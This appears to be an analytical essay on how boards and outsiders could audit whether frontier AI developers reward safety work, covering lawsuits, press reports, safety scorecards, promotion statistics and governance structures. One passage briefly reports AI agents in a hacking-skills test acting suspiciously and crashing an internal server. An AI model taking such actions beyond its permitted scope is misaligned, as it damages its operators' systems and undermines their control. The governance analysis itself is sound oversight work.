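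The risks of speaking also affect who speaks. Someone who has already sold shares worth millions has less to lose from a dispute than a new recruit whose visa depends on her job. Whistleblowers are therefore likely to be senior or to have already left, and some of what they know will be out of date.

### What lawsuits bring out

Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, produced the largest set of internal records about a frontier developer. In October 2025 Musk's lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever under oath. He confirmed that before OpenAI's independent directors dismissed Sam Altman, he had written them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He also testified that most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved.

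The memo is genuine, so it is strong evidence of what Sutskever believed in 2023, but much weaker evidence that each of its claims was true. The same applies to any internal message. An engineer's email complaining that "we never get any chips" shows that she was frustrated, but an allocation log would be better evidence of how many chips she got.

Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable purpose, so neither side had much reason to discuss how the company divided its compute. It is unclear whether any trial exhibit recorded the Superalignment team's requests. Each side also chose documents that helped its case, and Musk owns a competitor. A judge can let a company keep trade secrets sealed, and a settlement before trial keeps almost everything private. Developers that nobody sues don't appear in court records.

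Outsiders can also buy shares in Anthropic now that it is listed. It is a Delaware company, so its shareholders can ask to inspect board minutes and the papers directors received if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, and shareholders often have to keep what they find confidential. An inspection could still show whether the board ever received figures on safety staffing or compute.

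### What reporters hear about

Most of the direct evidence about compute requests and exit agreements comes from investigative reporting. Vox's story on OpenAI's exit terms was especially reliable because Vox published the documents and OpenAI quickly changed the terms, which it would hardly have done if the documents had been false.

Kahn's six sources agree that OpenAI refused the Superalignment team's compute requests, so it very likely did. But their accounts are not six separate pieces of evidence about the company's priorities, because members of the same team may be remembering the same refusal. The sources disagreed about why OpenAI refused, and a reporter would need sources from outside the team to explain it, such as the managers who refused the requests.

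Reporters also have little reason to write that a safety team asked for 500 chips and got them. Suppose two developers each refuse ten requests a year, but the first also grants 90 and the second grants none. If reporters learn only of the refusals, the two will look the same in the press. News stories are therefore better evidence that something happened than of how common it is.

### How scorecards grade developers

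The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For the July 2026 edition, seven volunteer experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using public material and an optional company survey.

| Developer | Overall grade | Score | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
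| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focuses on another of the index's findings, that the top four companies had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. This finding is useful evidence because anyone can check it by comparing the old policies with the new ones. The index's grades are less precise than they look, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that they do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

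Incentives play a very small part. The four governance indicators in the 2025 edition covered a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. Whistleblowing policies affect whether staff can object, but none of the four measured bonuses, promotions or the compute that safety teams receive. The latest edition also has four governance indicators, out of 37 in total.

The six domains seem to count about equally, since a simple average of Anthropic's domain grades gives 2.55, close to its published score of 2.66. If the four governance indicators also count equally, each makes up one twenty-fourth of the total, and a company that improved by a full letter grade on one of them would gain about 0.04 points. A gain that small wouldn't matter in most comparisons, but OpenAI missed a C+ by only 0.02, so its widely reported fall from C+ to C could have depended on a single reviewer's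 opinion.

The reviewers have views of their own. One, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, an advocacy group that supported Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring in court. The institute received $10 million from Musk in 2015, yet his company xAI got an F, so simple favouritism towards donors does not explain the grades well.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) uses a method that is easier to check. It scores each developer one or zero on each indicator and prints the evidence beside the score. CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* awards a point for explaining how the company acquires training data, citing a passage that describes its web crawler and paid contractors. CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero for a more general list of sources. A reader can compare the passages and disagree with the scores. But the points are for disclosure, so a company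 could earn one by clearly describing a bad practice.

### Does it pay to answer the survey?

A developer that answers the Future of Life Institute's survey can disclose facts that reviewers would not find elsewhere. In a response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the government institutes and independent laboratories that had tested its o3 model. The 2025 edition also counted survey participation as an indicator under information sharing, so a company could gain a little just by replying.

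A frank answer helps a developer only if reviewers would otherwise assume something worse. Suppose a developer's real practice on some indicator deserves a D. Answering truthfully raises its grade if reviewers give silent companies an F, but lowers it if they give silent companies the benefit of the doubt and a C. The developer can also answer only the flattering questions, and reviewers can't check its answers against internal records.

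Reviewers could reduce this advantage by marking unanswered questions separately from bad answers, and by giving more credit for answers that an embedded evaluator has confirmed. A question such as "What share of safety teams' compute requests did you grant last year?" would then be worth asking. At present a developer could reply "95%", and the panel could not tell whether its safety teams had stopped making requests.

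## What should a board ask for?

Unlike a scorecard panel, a developer's directors can check its claim that it grants 95% of its safety teams' compute requests, because they can order staff to hand over the request log. To find out what the company rewards in practice, directors would need six kinds of record.

| Record | Question it answers | What could mislead the board |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion files | Did people get credit for safety work, and did raising a concern count against anyone? | Managers may leave the real reason out of the file |
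| Bonus criteria and payments | Who gains if a model launches on time? | Managers may apply pressure that no plan mentions |
| Compute requests | How long did each team wait, and what did managers refuse? | Teams may stop asking after enough refusals |
| Log of safety holds | Who proposed each hold, who decided, and who overruled whom? | Staff may not record a hold they expected to lose |
| Exit interviews | Did people leave because of the company's priorities? | Leavers who still own shares may keep quiet |
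| Anonymous staff survey | Do managers' actions match what they say about safety? | The unhappiest people may already have left |

Waiting times can show differences in how managers treat teams that don't show up in refusal rates. Suppose managers grant 75% of requests from both safety and capability teams, but capability teams get their chips after four days and safety teams after 25. A safety team that asks five weeks before a launch then has ten days left for its experiment. Managers may have a fair reason for the delay, for example if safety teams ask for larger blocks of chips, so the auditor should compare requests of similar size.

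The log of holds has to include holds that managers rejected and decisions to continue after a warning. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, describes several such decisions before the Hugging Face breach. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test of hacking skills, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July. These decisions may have seemed reasonable at the time, but a log that gave a name and a reason for each decision would show directors whether anybody had asked for a longer stop.

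Exit interviews and surveys depend on trust. Someone outside the leaver's management chain should do the exit interview, and perhaps repeat it six months later, when the leaver has a new job and less to fear. If 50 safety staff work in teams of six or seven, survey results for each team could reveal who said what, so the auditor should report only on groups of ten or more.

### Who would do the work?

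Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes an internal audit team that reports to the board instead of to senior management. Such teams are common at banks and other listed companies. The head of internal audit tells directors how far they can trust the chief risk officer's reports on how large the risks are. Schuett found no public evidence of an internal audit function at any frontier developer.

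The team could also hear from staff who are afraid of their managers. An engineer who thinks her research lead is ignoring a dangerous test result could tell an auditor, who would report her concern to the directors without any secrets leaving the company.

Schuett warns that auditors take up researchers' time and can delay launches, that executives find informal ways to influence the auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. This shortage of expertise matters less for an incentive audit, because reading a bonus plan doesn't require much knowledge of how models work.

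*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a team could operate. It distinguishes audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of governance, which includes how a company approves releases and overrides its own controls. Governance audits are the cheapest and least disruptive because they rely mainly on interviews and documents. An incentive audit would be a governance audit.

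A company with excellent paperwork can pass a governance audit even if its practices are poor. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but had left known security holes open. An auditor should therefore trace some cases from beginning to end. For compute, the auditor would pick a request and check the data centre's own logs to see when the job started, instead of accepting a manager's summary.

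Gomez and colleagues think the best balance is a permanent in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists. This would suit an audit of pay, because each side can watch for the other's bias. In-house auditors probably own the company's shares, and an outside firm may hope to sell the company other services.

High-risk areas usually get an audit once a year, which is frequent enough for promotions but too slow for launches. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover about three launches. A board could read the compute logs and hold logs every quarter. After an incident, it could also order a rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks. Setting the quarterly dates in advance also makes requests for records routine, so executives have less reason to take them as accusations.

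### A promotion test

Suppose a developer has 50 safety staff and 150 capability staff. In one year it promotes 6 of the safety staff, or 12%, and 30 of the capability staff, or 20%. Four more promotions in safety would have made the rates equal, though a safety researcher who saw these figures might feel cheated.

To allow for luck, an auditor can calculate the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance:

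√(0.12 × 0.88 / 50 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 150) = 0.056

The 95% interval is the 8-point gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors (about 11 points), so it runs from 19 points below the capability rate to 3 points above it. The figures are therefore consistent with a company that badly holds back its safety staff or one that slightly favours them.

A board that looked at only one year would probably miss a real problem. If the company's true promotion rates were 12% and 20%, the interval for the difference between them would exclude zero in only about 29% of years. The table shows the effect of pooling several years with the same rates.

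| Years pooled | Safety staff promoted | Capability staff promoted | 95% interval for safety minus capability | Chance of detecting a true gap of 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 50 | 30 of 150 | −19 to +3 points | 29% |
| 3 | 18 of 150 | 90 of 450 | −14 to −2 points | 69% |
| 5 | 30 of 250 | 150 of 750 | −13 to −3 points | 89% |

Pooling three years of data would be enough here to make chance an unlikely explanation. The pooled intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, though, because the years are not independent: many of the same people appear in each, and one manager who dislikes safety work can lower the rate every year. Reorganisations also make pooling harder. At OpenAI, which has repeatedly rearranged its preparedness work, an auditor might struggle to say who counted as safety staff in each of the three years.

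A gap that isn't due to luck may still have an innocent cause. Suppose the company promotes 25 of its 100 junior capability staff and 5 of the 50 senior ones. If 40 of the 50 safety staff are senior, we would expect 6.5 promotions at the same rates (a quarter of 10 plus a tenth of 40). They got 6, so seniority explains nearly all of the gap. But if 40 of the safety staff are junior, we would expect 11 promotions, and the company has treated them slightly worse than the raw figures suggest.

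Matching by tenure also matters because companies seldom promote people in their first year, so a team that has just doubled in size will have a low promotion rate under any manager. Matching by grade can hide unfairness, however. If the company hires safety researchers one grade below capability researchers with the same experience, a comparison within each grade will look fair, so the auditor should also compare starting grades.

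None of this shows why a particular person missed a promotion. To find out, the auditor could read the files of the 44 safety staff whom the company didn't promote, and of 44 capability staff with the same grades and tenure whom it also didn't promote. At an hour per file, this would take two people a little over a week. Finding even one case where a manager marked someone down for having "slowed the spring launch" would be more useful to the directors than two more years of statistics. Complaints about a researcher's tone that begin only after she raised a concern are a subtler warning sign.

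The auditor's reading may be biased, so experienced researchers from outside the company could check it by ranking a sample of the files without seeing the managers' ratings or decisions. If they consistently ranked the safety cases higher than the managers had, the company was probably undervaluing safety work.

### Does the board have the power?

Whether a board can act on these records over the executives' objections depends largely on who can replace its directors.

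Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. The founders control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, ordinary shareholders can't force an audit.

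The trust has a board majority only if it fills all four of its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post (loops, 2026), reports that one was vacant on 7 October, before the listing. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. If the board had split along those lines over an incentive audit, he would have had the deciding vote on an audit of his own management.

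The obvious sponsor for an audit is the board's safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Both hold the trust's seats on the board. The nominations and governance committee would be a poor place to send the results because the president, Daniela Amodei, sits on it.

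The trustees would have to work through the directors they choose. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the company's filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing lets the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This matters less for an incentive audit than for a decision about a dangerous model. One of the trustees, Ben Bernanke, chaired the Federal Reserve when it reviewed bankers' pay.

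OpenAI's foundation has stronger formal powers. In October 2025 the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring in return for commitments. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company must also give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge, and the foundation's board makes the final decision on what is reasonable. A committee that wanted auditors could probably insist on them.

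The committee has used some of its authority. Not For Private Gain reports that its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for information had delayed others. But in September 2026 the coalition found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Without such staff, part-time directors are unlikely to read 88 promotion files.

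Pay may also fall outside the committee's remit. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI has not publicly explained how broadly it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders don't know whether a launch bonus counts. If it doesn't, the company's compensation committee, which must consist of independent directors, could order the audit instead.

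Overlapping boards limit the OpenAI Foundation's independence. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee's other three members also sat on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and the committee. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

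Alphabet and Meta have ordinary boards that could order an audit of any division. But Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of Meta's, so directors who defy them can lose their seats. The conflict of interest is greater at Meta, because Zuckerberg is also the chief executive whose decisions the auditors would examine. Elon Musk has similar control over SpaceX, and therefore over xAI.

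Founder control can also make an audit easier, because a founder who wants one can order it immediately, even if investors think it a waste of money. It also means that a founder who refuses an audit could hardly blame the shareholders.

### Can a safety bonus backfire?

Executives can receive a safety bonus even for a year with a fatal accident. This matters to directors who might add such a bonus after an audit finds that their company pays bonuses for launches and nothing for safety. In April 2010, the drilling company Transocean's rig Deepwater Horizon exploded, killing 11 people. Transocean still paid its executives safety bonuses for that year and, based on its own statistics, called it the company's best year for safety.

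A developer could repeat the mistake by counting documents. A team that earns a bonus for completing 20 risk assessments will complete 20, whether or not anyone reads them. Counting incidents is worse, because staff can improve the figure by hiding them. Let B be the bonus an employee loses if she reports an incident, q the chance that it comes to light anyway, and P the extra penalty for having hidden it. If she thinks only about money, she will report it when

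B < q·(B + P)

If an engineer would lose a $50,000 bonus by reporting an incident, and a hidden incident has a 20% chance of being discovered, the penalty for hiding it would have to be more than $200,000 on top of the lost bonus. Few companies would impose that. Letting her keep the bonus if she reports the incident herself would be simpler. Reporting then costs her nothing, so even a small penalty for hiding the incident is enough.

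In American aviation, pilots who report their own unintentional violations within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. An AI developer could also reward reports, but paying for every one would attract trivial reports and might tempt someone to cause a problem in order to report it. Giving credit in promotion reviews for reports that other staff have confirmed would be safer than a fixed payment.

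Rewarding reports does little for an evaluator whose only finding is that the model needs another month of tests. She needs pay that doesn't depend on the launch date, which means cash instead of shares and no launch bonus. But if she takes $300,000 in cash and the shares then triple in value, she misses out on $600,000. Good evaluators might refuse those terms or move to a capability team. The company could pay them extra to compensate, and limit the arrangement to the few people whose judgement can stop a launch.

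Changing pay does not protect the audit itself from Goodhart's law. If executives know that the board counts refused compute requests, they can leave requests unanswered or persuade teams to withdraw them. If the board counts promotions, they can give people grander titles without more authority.

Rotating the measures makes manipulating them less worthwhile. Suppose the auditor has 12 possible measures and picks three at random after the year ends. A manager who manipulates one of them has only a 25% chance of benefiting. Rotation can leave gaps in the data, though, and a promotion test needs several years of comparable data. The auditor can mostly avoid this problem by saving the raw records for all 12 measures every year and analysing only the three drawn, so that if promotions are drawn in the third year, the earlier records are available.

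### Who checks the directors?

American technology companies usually pay their directors partly in shares. A director with $5 million of stock would lose $250,000 if an audit led to a delay that cut the share price by 5%. Even without suppressing the findings, she could argue for waiting for another year of data, and after a single year of the promotion test her argument would be statistically sound. To make putting off action harder, the board could decide before it sees any results how large a gap would lead to action, and over how many years.

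Paying cash rather than shares to the directors who oversee the audit would help reduce bias, but they may have other reasons to favor the company. OpenAI's foundation owns 26% of the company, a stake that Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion, so even a director with no shares may want the share price to rise. Two directors who joined both of OpenAI's boards also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

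The best protection is to send the full report to someone with less to lose. At Anthropic, that could be the trustees, who can replace the directors they elected. OpenAI has agreed to make senior staff available to the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of one of the foundation's committees available twice a year. The office could ask at one of those meetings whether the board has ever commissioned an incentive audit, and what it did about the results.
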